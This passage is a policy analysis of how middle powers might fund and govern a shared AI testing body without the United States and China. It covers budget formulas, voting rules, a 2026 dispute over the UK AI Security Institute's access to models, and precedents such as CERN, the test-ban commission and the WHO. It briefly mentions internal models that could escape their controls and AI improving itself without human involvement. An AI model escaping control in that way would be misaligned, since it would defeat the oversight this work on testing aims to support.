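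But the same reaction could stop a middle-power body from forming, because two large free-riders would be outside it from the start. When the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, Australia's environment minister, Robert Hill, responded similarly, saying he did not think the protocol could succeed without the Americans. Whether governments react this way may depend largely on which countries they compare themselves with. Canada might resent paying if France did not, but take the absence of the United States for granted.

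McEvoy and colleagues let players vote on the minimum membership before deciding whether to join. When the best outcome needed everyone's contribution, groups usually formed and most were the right size. When half of the players were enough and further contributions added no benefit, groups formed only slightly more than half of the time. The efficient half-sized group formed in 23 per cent of trials, and the full group in 18 per cent, even though half of its members' contributions were wasted. The published version of the study, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), concludes that players often deliberately blocked groups that would have been profitable.

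The order in which players decide also matters. In the *Not It* experiment, groups of ten students could join or opt out at any moment and saw each other's decisions in real time. If too few joined, nobody paid. When only three had to join, enough did so in 96 per cent of trials. When the cost was higher and six had to join, enough did so in 62 per cent, and most of the first decisions were refusals. McEvoy had predicted this race to opt out, because players who refuse early leave the cost to those who have not yet decided. Founders of a testing body could ask all the likely members to answer on the same day, which would at least remove the advantage of refusing early.

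### From laboratories to governments

The participants in such experiments are mostly students playing for small sums. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, they earned about €24 on average for two hours. All four players in a group had the same resources and knew exactly what the fund would pay. Unlike governments, they did not need a parliament's approval or face replacement after an election.

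Enforcement was also easier than it would be between states, because members of the organisation contributed automatically. In an additional test, members could withhold their points but faced an effective punishment if they did. These members took longer to learn the game, but the results were otherwise not significantly different. A testing body would have no comparable way to punish a government.

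Other differences could make governments more successful than students. Governments can talk for months, draft a detailed treaty and offer each other concessions in unrelated negotiations. They also have professional staff to assess deals, although a minister may reject a worthwhile deal that voters consider unfair.

The experiments are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would. The refusal to subsidise free-riders is the finding most likely to apply to governments, because it appeared in several designs and resembles arguments politicians make in public. The percentages depend on the payoffs the experimenters chose, so the 62 per cent is not an estimate of the chance that six governments will found a testing body.

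### Dividing the bill

Members of a testing body can each decide what to give, or they can agree on a budget and divide it by a formula. International organisations call the resulting shares assessed contributions. Using a formula changes how much a government pays for extra testing.

In the earlier example with adjustable spending, the keenest of the ten states stopped at 40 million because it paid the full cost of every extra million. Suppose a formula charges each state in proportion to its benefit. The keenest state has 40 of the group's total of 145, so it pays about 28 per cent of each extra million. It now wants spending to rise until

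40/G = 40/145, so G = 145.

A state with a v of 5 pays 5/145 of each extra million and also wants a budget of 145 million. All ten states therefore agree on the best budget for the group.

The members agree on the budget only because their shares match their benefits. If the state that values testing most had to pay half of the bill, it would want a budget of 80 million. A state with a v of 5 that paid 1 per cent would want 500 million. Since nobody can observe what testing is worth to a government, a treaty would probably base shares on national income instead, and the members would disagree about the budget.

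The table illustrates such a formula with the nine governments that signed the Paris declaration, as listed by the Government of the Netherlands, though none of them has agreed to fund a shared body. It divides a budget of £100 million a year in proportion to rounded estimates of national income, first among all nine and then without Japan, the largest payer.

| Government | National income, roughly ($ trillion) | Payment with all nine (£ million) | Payment without Japan (£ million) |
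|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.3 | 26.6 | None |
| United Kingdom | 4.0 | 24.8 | 33.7 |
| France | 3.4 | 21.0 | 28.7 |
| Canada | 2.3 | 14.2 | 19.4 |
| Netherlands | 1.3 | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| Norway | 0.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Finland | 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Bahrain | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Sierra Leone | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A funding formula that looks fair at the start can lead more members to leave once one does. If Japan left, every other member's bill would rise by about 36 per cent. If the others refused to pay more, the budget would fall to about £73 million. If Britain then left too, France would owe about £43 million, roughly twice its original payment.

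A ceiling on contributions would make the body less dependent on its largest payers. If no member could pay more than £20 million, Japan, Britain, France and Canada would each pay that amount. Losing Japan would then cost the body £20 million instead of almost £27 million. But the Netherlands would have to pay £12 million from the start instead of £8 million, and the other small members' bills would also rise by about half.

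Voluntary contributions avoid arguments over the formula and let a keen government pay more than its share of national income, but they also bring back the incentive to wait for others to pay. A body could use assessed contributions for its permanent staff and secure site, which every test needs, and voluntary ones for projects it can cancel if the money does not arrive.

### Earmarks, notice periods and deposits

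Governments often earmark voluntary contributions, meaning they restrict the money to a particular purpose. Canada, for example, might pay £5 million for tests in French. An earmark gives a government more of what it wants and a result ministers can show to voters, so it may bring in money the body would not otherwise receive.

Canada's £5 million earmark for French tests has no effect if the body had already planned to spend £8 million on them. The body can use Canada's money for those tests and move £5 million of its general funds elsewhere. Governments may also earmark so much that nobody pays for the building, the computers or urgent tests that no member requested. To guard against this, the body could require 20 per cent of every earmarked payment to go to general costs. Canada's £5 million would then provide £4 million for French tests and £1 million for the rest of the body's work.

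A notice period removes the free year that made leaving attractive in the repeated version of the ten-state example. A member that must pay during that year gains nothing by leaving if the body then closes. The rule does less to deter a member whose departure would not close the body. Two years' notice would delay that member's savings, but at a discount factor of 0.9 the delay would reduce their present value by only 19 per cent.

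Nobody can force a sovereign state to pay during its notice period, so the body could ask members for a deposit when they join, which they would lose if they left without notice. The deposits would also give the body a reserve to fund an extra year of testing after a member leaves, and the departing member would already have paid for that year. It would be hard, though, to persuade finance ministries to pay two years' contributions in advance.

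Multi-year commitments protect the body's budget when a member elects a less supportive government, but they make governments more cautious about joining. The founders would also have to decide when each commitment ends. If all commitments end in the same year, members can renew through conditional pledges, each promising to pay only if the others do. However, a single bad year could then end the body. Staggered end dates spread that risk, but the first government to renew has to commit before it knows what the others will do.

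### Votes and late payments

Voting rules determine whether the states that pay most also control the budget. With one vote per member, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland, Bahrain and Sierra Leone would form a majority of the nine members while paying only about 13 per cent of the bill. They could vote for expensive new programmes and leave the other four to pay for most of them, which would give Japan good reason to stay out.

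If votes were proportional to payments, Japan and Britain could pass a budget together with just over 51 per cent of the vote. Under a two-thirds rule, they would need at least one more country. But if Japan left, Britain would hold almost 34 per cent of the votes, enough to block any decision alone under that rule. The treaty could instead require a majority of members as well as a majority of payments. Japan and Britain would then need three other governments, and the five smallest payers would need at least two of the larger ones.

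A body can also suspend the vote of a member that falls behind, as the United Nations can in its General Assembly once a member owes two years' contributions. This penalty is weak when members place little value on their votes. A state that saves £8 million by not paying and values its vote at £1 million will give up the vote. Taking away the state's place in the testing queue would be more effective and would save the body some work.

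Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, studied communities that managed shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations. She found that lasting arrangements tended to use graduated sanctions, starting with a small penalty and increasing it if the offence continued. A testing body could publish the names of members three months behind on their contributions, move them to the back of the testing queue after six, and suspend their votes and confidential reports after a year. If small penalties work, most late payers should settle their debts after the first or second step. The body could check this from its own accounts within a few years.

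Ostrom also found that the people who monitored these arrangements were usually users themselves or answered to them. In a testing body, two member governments could audit the others' contributions each year, in rotation. The audits would be most useful for checking contributions in kind, for example, whether a country that had promised three experienced testers had sent them.

Sanctions would be hardest to apply to the largest payer. If Japan were £27 million behind, the other members might hesitate to suspend it because they feared it would leave and their own bills would rise. The treaty could make the early penalties automatic, so no government would have to propose them and Japan would know about them before joining.

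## What if the countries that make the models stay out?

Even if every member paid on time, a testing body could still have nothing important to test. Money buys staff, computers and a secure site, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model, and the developer's home government can tell it not to. The standard models of public goods and clubs omit this problem because they treat money as the only thing a group needs. A body without the United States and China would depend on outsiders for access to the AI models it needs to test.

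### What uncertain access does to the budget

In the ten-state example, the states value the testing body at 40, 30, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5. The four that value it most gain 105 in total and can pay its cost of 100, but only if the body can do its work.

Suppose instead that members must spend the 100 before they know whether developers will cooperate. The chance of access is p, and the body is worthless without it. A group whose members value a working body at V in total then gains pV on average, so it can cover the cost only if

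pV ≥ 100.

| Chance of access | Total value the group needs | Smallest group that can pay | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 4 states | 5 |
| 90% | 111 | 5 states | 3.5 |
| 80% | 125 | 6 states | 0 |
| 75% | 133 | 8 states | 1.25 |
| 70% | 143 | All 10 | 1.5 |
| 65% | 154 | None | None |

The group of four fails if the chance drops below about 95 per cent. At 80 per cent, the body needs six states, and they only break even. Below about 69 per cent, even all ten states together would not break even.

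The testing body needs permission from both the developer and its government, so fairly small doubts about each add up. If each says yes nine times out of ten, independently of the other, the chance of access is 81 per cent. Agreements with several developers help if one company changes its mind, but they help much less if the companies are all American and the US government stops them all at once.

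Members could reduce the risk by delaying some of the spending. If they can hold back 40 of the 100 until a developer agrees, and the chance of agreement is 80 per cent, the expected cost falls to 92, which five states can cover. But the body has to hire testers and build a secure site early, since no developer would hand over an unreleased model before those were ready.

### Paying first and bargaining later

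Suppose an electricity company builds a power station beside the only coal mine in the region. Once the station is finished, the mine's owner can raise the price of coal, because the company cannot move the station. Economists call this hold-up. Whoever controls an essential input can demand concessions after others have made investments they can't recover. If the company expects this, it may decide not to build the station.

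The four keenest states would be in the same position after spending their 100, which they could not recover. The body would be worth 105 to them with access and nothing without it, so they would do better to accept any demand that costs them less than 105. Before spending the money, they would have refused any demand that cost more than 5. If they split the 105 equally with the access holder, they end up 47.5 worse off than if they had never started. An equal split would leave the group of ten 27.5 worse off. The ten would refuse to start if they expected to give up more than about 31 per cent of the benefit.

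A developer could demand something other than money, such as the right to edit reports before publication or to rule out certain tests. A government could ask to see the results before the members do, or refuse to give staff from particular countries access to the model.

Electricity companies protect themselves by signing a long-term coal contract before they build a plant. A testing body could similarly get written access agreements before it hired anyone. A court can enforce a contract against a mine owner, but an agreement with an AI company would not bind the company's government. The body would probably be safer spending on things that stay useful if a country refuses access, such as testers who can also work on models that anyone can download.

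### How Britain lost access to a model

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best test of how reliable access to models is. It tests models under voluntary agreements and, according to a description published by UK Parliament, is "not a regulator itself". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models, and that only legislation could change this.

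The difficulty predates the current American administration. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the British institute could not get some developers' models before release, despite the companies' agreement at the November 2023 AI safety summit (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*). The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute. In 2025 the two governments promised to advance that partnership (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*).

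By June 2026 the arrangement seemed to be working well. A minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check such statements for individual models. When an MP or peer asked in January which developers had given the institute early access, the minister responsible replied that the government does not give a running commentary on testing (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*).

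Then, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, and the institute was not among them. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. But he also wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

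The reason is less certain. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). Politico relied on two anonymous sources, one a senior American official, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The White House and both companies did not initially respond to Reuters's questions about it (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*).

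The request is well sourced, though those reports contain no official acknowledgement of it. Whether it explains why Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier is less clear. Some British officials suspected that Washington was behind that decision but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting.

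The American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That seems to conflict with the British test of Astra, unless American agencies had already finished reviewing it. A rule that only put American agencies first could still do a lot of damage, because if a company released a model on the day the American review ended, British testers would have no time to examine it before its release.

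### What Britain got back

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision, though Trump's spokespeople and the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026)). The next day, Britain's Cabinet Office announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the American government, but did not list the models (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)).

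In a speech that day, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, named one of them, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the reported American request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his speech confirms that testing was under way but not that either company had handed over a model it had previously withheld. He also said that ministers had worked to "retain" access, which leaves open whether it had ever stopped. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

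Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The restriction may have lasted longer.

Narayan credited weeks of talks, including some at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. The reports describe lobbying but no British concession, so the case shows that an outsider can interrupt a testing programme, but not that anyone won a concession for resuming it. Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, telling Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

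These accounts name five models from 2026, and the institute had access to four of them: Mythos, Fable, Astra and Argon. That share happens to match the 80 per cent used in the ten-state example. Five models are far too few for an estimate, and journalists are more likely to report a refusal than a routine test.

A new body would probably find it harder to get access to unreleased models than Britain, which has three years of experience with the developers and a close intelligence partnership with Washington. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes how officials have begun to treat AI models as security "capabilities" whose release needs control. Governments share such capabilities with a few allies they trust. Washington might let British testers examine an unreleased model but refuse a body whose staff also reported to eight or nine other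 governments.

### What members could test without permission

Members could test a model once it was on sale, as any customer can. This would catch dangers that the developer had missed, and the testers could use the same version as the public. But the warning would come after criminals had had a chance to use the model. Customers also usually get a model with its safeguards on, so testers may struggle to find out what it could do if somebody bypassed them.

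Some AI models are offered only to selected customers. Google said it would limit Gemini to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. In June, the American government, which had restricted Anthropic's models, released Mythos to some American companies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). A foreign testing body could not have bought access to either model as an ordinary customer.

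Anyone can download open-weight models, and testers can change them and switch off their safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests some of them to see how capabilities spread, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, so a shared testing body could examine a large part of China's output without asking the Chinese government.

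Developers and governments can't hold up the testing of open-weight models by withdrawing access, because the testers keep their own copy. However, a dangerous open-weight model can't be recalled after release, so the findings mainly help governments prepare. This approach also misses the closed models that worry governments most, and it would gradually become less useful if developers stopped publishing their best models.

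### Legal and market pressure on developers

A government can make access to models for testing a condition of selling in its market. Britain's governing Labour Party promised binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful models, but more than a year after the election the government had introduced no bill, according to the LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The plans ministers announced in October 2026 concern essential services and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Britain would learn more about failures from these reports, but the plans do not include a power to demand models for testing.

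Such a power would work on a developer that was merely reluctant. But if the US government had forbidden the company to share the model, the company would almost certainly keep its product out of Britain rather than break American law.

The European Union already has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, require access to a model through the developer's interface or source code, and either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

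A shared testing body might apply to be one of the Commission's independent experts. It would be working for the Commission, which has to protect trade secrets and could not simply pass the results to Canada or Japan. The law also lets the Commission investigate models but does not set up routine testing of every model before release. A developer can avoid most of the rules by keeping a model off the European market and giving up its European sales.

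Countries without such a law could bargain together over what they buy. Suppose giving access would cost a developer 10 in staff time and the risk of leaks, and each of four governments buys services that earn the developer a profit of 4. If one government threatens to stop buying, the developer can ignore it, because it would lose only 4. If all four make the threat, the developer would lose 16 by refusing, so it does better to give access. To make refusing worthwhile, it would have to persuade two of the four to keep buying, perhaps with a discount.

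The four governments would also lose a useful product if they carried out the threat, so each would prefer to leave it to the others. If Washington opposed the deal, a developer that expected to lose 20 by annoying its own government would rather lose the 16.

Developers have their own reasons to let testers in, since an independent check may reassure customers. Several promised in Paris to support independent evaluation, but they still choose the evaluator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the British institute faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. A developer could fully keep its promise by admitting one of those, without ever dealing with a middle-power body.

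### Models that never leave the company

A developer may use its strongest model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. Such a model can still be dangerous if it escapes its controls, somebody steals it, or the company uses it to build a successor that nobody outside the company has examined. The Straits Times reported that the British institute's directors told the prime minister in November 2026 that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

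Testing products and open-weight models doesn't cover a model that its developer hasn't released in either form. Governments also can't put pressure on the developer by refusing to buy the model, because it isn't for sale. The EU's rules mainly cover models on its market, so the Commission would have a much weaker legal case for regulating a model that a company used only for its own research in California.

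If the countries that make the models stay out, a shared body can only ask developers to cooperate. Before he warned Parliament about self-improving AI, Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A shared body could ask the same questions, and a worried company might give useful answers. It would be better if developers let the body's testers work inside their companies, but the developers could withdraw that permission at any time.

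### How much would survive a refusal?

A refusal would therefore not make the body worthless, as the first table assumed. Let w be the share of its value that members would still get from released products and open-weight models. A group's expected benefit is then

[p + (1 − p)w] × V.

If access is 80 per cent likely and the body keeps half of its value without it, the expected benefit is 90 per cent of V, and five states can pay for the body instead of six. If it keeps 70 per cent, all ten states together could just pay for it even if no developer ever gave it special access, because 70 per cent of 145 is 101.5.

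Having something else to test also protects members against hold-up. When w is 0.7, access adds 43.5 to what the ten states get from the body, so they would never concede more than that for it. With nothing else to test, they might concede up to 145. If they split the 43.5 equally with the access holder, they would keep benefits of about 123 and still come out ahead.

Nobody has measured w, and it would differ between members. Kenya might lose little if it mainly wanted to know whether popular products help fraudsters in Kiswahili. Britain would lose much more, since it wants to learn what the next model can do to its computer networks before anyone else has it. A body that could not rely on access to unreleased models should recruit members that care about products already in use, but the governments with the most money to contribute are often the most interested in unreleased models.

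### What Washington and Beijing might do

The American government might simply tolerate a middle-power testing body. It would cost the United States nothing, American companies would get free checks of their products, and American officials could read whatever the body published. The body could offer more in return for access to American models, such as confidential details of a flaw before anyone else saw them. This trade would be worth making if the body found flaws that American testers had missed. It would first have to show that it could do so on models it could already get.

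Separate deals are a bigger danger because they look friendly. If Washington offered early access to the national institutes of the two keenest of the ten states, those two would need the shared body less, and the value they put on it would fall from 40 and 30 to 10 each. The ten states' total would fall from 145 to 95, so they could no longer pay for the body, even though nothing had changed for the other eight. Britain's October arrangement is a deal of this kind. Burnham has offered other countries the British institute's expertise, but he cannot offer them Anthropic's models.

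Washington could retaliate without tariffs by asking companies to withhold models, as it reportedly did in September. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation that month as a "globalist scheme", and he might see a new international testing body the same way. The quick reversal over Britain suggests that Washington did not want a long dispute with a close ally. It might be less lenient with a body that included several countries with weaker ties.

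China has less to withhold as long as its companies keep publishing their models. Beijing might even welcome an institution that the United States did not lead, though an enthusiastic Chinese endorsement would make Washington more suspicious of it. In September 2026 Washington announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. If the talks went well, a body that tested both countries' models might look less like taking sides. But the two powers might also settle the important questions between themselves and leave middle powers with the costs of testing and no influence over the result.

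### Partners in Paris and San Francisco

The United States has also offered several likely members a competing partnership. On 15 November 2026, six days after the Paris declaration, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine other countries under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the technologies and supply chains that AI depends on. The other nine were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to Anews. An American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

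Britain and Japan signed in both Paris and San Francisco. In the earlier illustration of how the Paris signatories might split a £100 million budget, these two paid just over half. Adding the Netherlands brings the share to almost 60 per cent. A middle-power body would thus depend heavily on governments that had also just promised to work more closely with the United States.

The two commitments are formally compatible. Pax Silica deals with transport, energy, digital platforms and supply chains, and the declaration set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security, but no testing body. Britain and Japan might use their place in the initiative to ask for access on behalf of a shared body. But if Washington objected to the body, each would have to choose between a modest testing budget and its share in a much larger partnership, and would probably choose the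 partnership.

### The case for an American-led coalition

Some people would conclude that middle powers should join a coalition led by the United States instead of building their own, because the American government can ask the main developers to cooperate and they have good reason to listen. With the United States inside, the chance of access to the models might approach 100 per cent, and a small group could again fund the body. The United States could also easily pay for all of it. If a test revealed a serious danger, the American government could act directly against the company, whereas Canada or Norway could only stop using the product.

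The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have called for such a coalition. The British dispute gives their view some support, because Britain got its assurances by persuading Washington rather than by organising other middle powers.

The main doubt is whether the United States wants to lead. Its testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*), has a far smaller budget than the British institute, and the United States skipped the Network's last two joint testing exercises. Pax Silica shows that the United States will organise partners when it sees an American interest, but it has done so for supply chains rather than testing.

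American membership would not end hold-up either. If the United States led the body and supplied the models, it could threaten to withdraw them whenever it disliked a report, and a later administration could leave altogether. Other governments might also doubt a US-dominated body's favourable verdict on an American model.

If Washington offered to lead a well-funded testing coalition and guaranteed access in writing, most middle powers would be wise to accept, because no other arrangement would let them examine so many unreleased models. But if they wait for such an offer, they will meanwhile go without shared tests that they could already run on released and open-weight models.

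Founders could also leave room for the United States to join later and contribute models instead of money. In the ten-state example, raising the chance of access from 80 to 100 per cent would be worth 29 to the members if the body were useless without access, or 14.5 if it kept half its value when refused access. The largest contributor pays about 28 when all ten share the cost in proportion to their benefits. The members could therefore charge the United States nothing, give it every confidential report, and still gain from its membership.

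## How have joint bodies fared without the largest powers?

Governments have run joint bodies without the United States, and sometimes without China or Russia too. Five cases show how well the theories hold up in practice. CERN is the European particle-physics laboratory. The preparatory commission of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors for nuclear explosions, although its treaty is not in force. The World Health Organization (WHO) is losing its largest state funder. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited rich countries' greenhouse-gas emissions, and the International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences.

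| Body | What it supplies | Who pays | What members get that others don't | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Physics research and the machines for it | Members, by national income | Supply contracts and votes | Never joined, but helped pay for a machine |
| Test-ban commission | Monitoring for nuclear tests | Signatories, by the UN scale | Monitoring data and training | Signed but did not ratify |
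| WHO | Health standards, warnings and emergency help | Members, by the UN scale, plus voluntary donors | Votes | Gave notice and stopped paying |
| Kyoto Protocol | Lower emissions | Each country, for its own cuts | The right to trade emission permits | Signed but did not ratify |
| ICC | Trials for the gravest crimes | Members, by the UN scale | Votes and the right to nominate judges | Stayed out and imposed sanctions |

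The UN scale is the formula by which the United Nations divides its own budget, mainly according to national income.

### The laboratory that Europe built for itself

Twelve states signed CERN's founding convention, and the laboratory was established in 1954. According to CERN, its founders wanted to restore European science after the war and stop researchers from leaving. The United States did not oppose the project, and an American physicist, Isidor Rabi, helped start it with a proposal at a UNESCO conference in 1950.

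CERN's 25 members owe 1,232 million Swiss francs for 2026. Germany pays 20.4 per cent of this, Britain 15.1, France 13.0 and Italy 9.6, according to CERN's scale of contributions. No member dominates the budget as the United States dominated NATO's spending, so CERN comes close to Snidal's case of a group of states taking the place of a dominant one. European governments can afford a joint technical body. Britain's share of CERN's budget is worth about £176 million, more than two and a half times what it gave its own AI institute for 2025/26.

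Physicists publish CERN's results for everyone, but members also get business for their companies. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* compares each country's share of supply contracts with its share of the budget. If a country pays 5 per cent of the budget and its firms win only 4 per cent of the contracts, its ratio is 0.8 and CERN classes the country as "poorly balanced", which helps its firms in later tenders. This benefit is exclusive to members and grows with their payments.

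CERN also uses a double majority of the kind a testing treaty might adopt. Its finance committee can recommend the annual report only if a majority of the members voting support it and those supporters provide at least 51 per cent of all contributions, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). Germany, Britain and France together pay 48.5 per cent, so they cannot win a vote alone.

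Few members have left CERN. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, though Spain returned in 1983. Because of the Russian invasion, Ukraine, an associate member, could not pay half of its 2022 contribution. According to CERN, the full members covered the missing 500,000 francs in proportion to their shares. That was less than a thousandth of the budget, so it doesn't show what they would do if Germany left.

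The United States never joined CERN, but in 1997 it agreed to contribute $531 million towards the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main machine. The next collider would cost about 15 billion francs, or twelve years of members' contributions. Most of this would come from the regular budget, but CERN says it will also need outside money and mentions the United States in particular. The members hope to decide by 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026). Even after seventy years of success, a group without a dominant state may need help from one to fund its most expensive project.

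CERN's funding is an encouraging precedent for a testing body, but its independence would be harder to copy. CERN owns its accelerators, and no foreign government can switch them off. A testing body could own its computers but not the unreleased models it most wants to test. It would also spend much of its money on salaries, so it would have fewer contracts to share among its members' companies.

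### Monitoring for a treaty that is not in force

The UN General Assembly adopted the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996, but it takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them had not ratified it by September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. A minimum-participation clause that names the largest powers lets any one of them block a treaty, and this one has kept the test ban from taking effect for thirty years.

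The test-ban treaty's signatories got around the veto by funding a preparatory commission, whose staff started work in 1997. By the end of 2025, the commission had certified 293 of the 321 planned monitoring stations (CTBTO, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). The system detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Nuclear Testing*, 2026), but on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force. The founders of an AI testing body could likewise start with a provisional one, without waiting for every state they hoped would join.

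The commission's budget was $139.3 million in both 2025 and 2026, counting a euro as a dollar. The treaty text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) divides the eventual organisation's costs by the UN scale, adjusted for membership. On the WHO's version of that scale, the United States owes 22 per cent and China 20 per cent. If the same shares apply to the commission, the United States owes about $31 million a year and China about $28 million.

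China and the United States both seem to have paid at least part of their 2025 dues. By the end of that year the commission had collected 84.3 per cent of the dollar part of its dues and 83.5 per cent of the euro part. Neither figure could have been higher than 80 per cent if China had paid nothing, or 78 per cent if the United States had paid nothing. Both countries also host monitoring stations, and the United States made voluntary contributions.

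The commission is therefore a weak precedent for a body that must do without American and Chinese money. If both countries stopped paying, everyone else's dues would have to rise by about 72 per cent to keep the budget the same. Money is already tighter than it was a year earlier, when the collection rates were 95.4 and 93.4 per cent. Many of the stations are ageing, and members gave up $12.4 million of a $26.1 million surplus they could have taken back, mostly to keep the stations running.

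Paying for the system has not given the United States control over its findings. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret nuclear test. The commission's head, Robert Floyd, replied that its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion at the time of the alleged test, according to the Grenada Chronicle's *No evidence to support US claim China conducted nuclear blast test*. If an AI testing body reported on American and Chinese models, governments would need to trust that its funders did not control its findings either.

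The commission solved the problem of who pays for monitoring instruments in a field where they work from a distance. A seismometer in Norway can detect an explosion in North Korea without North Korea's permission. AI testers can similarly examine a product on sale or a downloadable model without the developer's permission, but they have no comparable way to examine a model that exists only on a company's own computers.

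### Who replaced American money at the WHO?

The WHO is the closest case to a natural experiment, because it had the United States as a member and then lost it. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid its dues for the then-current financial year. President Trump gave notice in January 2025. The notice period ended in January 2026 with about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid, according to NDTV's *Global Health Alert*. The notice clause could not make the United States pay, as the theory of funding rules would suggest. The WHO has not confirmed the withdrawal, and diplomats told reporters they would rather keep the matter vague.

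The WHO's base budget, which covers its regular work, was $4.97 billion for 2024 and 2025, according to Devex's *What you need to know about WHO’s 2026-2027 budget proposal*. The WHO had planned to spend $5.3 billion in 2026 and 2027, but members approved only $4.2 billion (WHO, 2025), about 15 per cent less than the previous budget and 21 per cent less than planned. Some press reports compare the $4.2 billion with $6.8 billion for 2024 and 2025, which makes the cut look much larger, but the $6.8 billion seems to include emergency and polio programmes that the WHO budgets separately.

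The other members chose a smaller budget rather than divide the American dues among themselves, which would have raised each member's bill by a further 28 per cent. WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025) calls this approach the "78% model", because it leaves out the American share of 22 per cent. Members did approve a 20 per cent rise in their own dues, as part of a plan from 2022. The table uses the WHO's draft figures to show how the rise affects a year's income.

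| | 2025 ($ million) | 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Dues from the United States | 126 (assessed) | Not counted |
| Dues from China | 88 | 138 |
| Dues from all other members | 360 | 400 |
| Total | 574 | 537 |

On paper, the rise replaced about 70 per cent of the American dues. More than half of the extra money comes from China, whose dues go up by $50 million, compared with $4 million for Germany and less than $2 million for Japan. A little over half of China's increase comes from the UN scale, which now gives it a larger share because its economy has grown. China had asked the WHO to study the 20 per cent rise further and avoid "rushing into any decisions", according to Health Policy Watch.

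China also promised $500 million over five years, but this includes the increase in its dues, as Bernama's *China Pledges US$500M to World Health Organisation Over Next 5 Years* (2025) shows. The extra dues, $50 million a year, make up half of the total, so the pledge is a smaller step toward leadership than it sounds. A Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026), *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, claims there was no record of specific payments 17 months later. That claim is hard to check, and Taiwan has its own dispute with Beijing.

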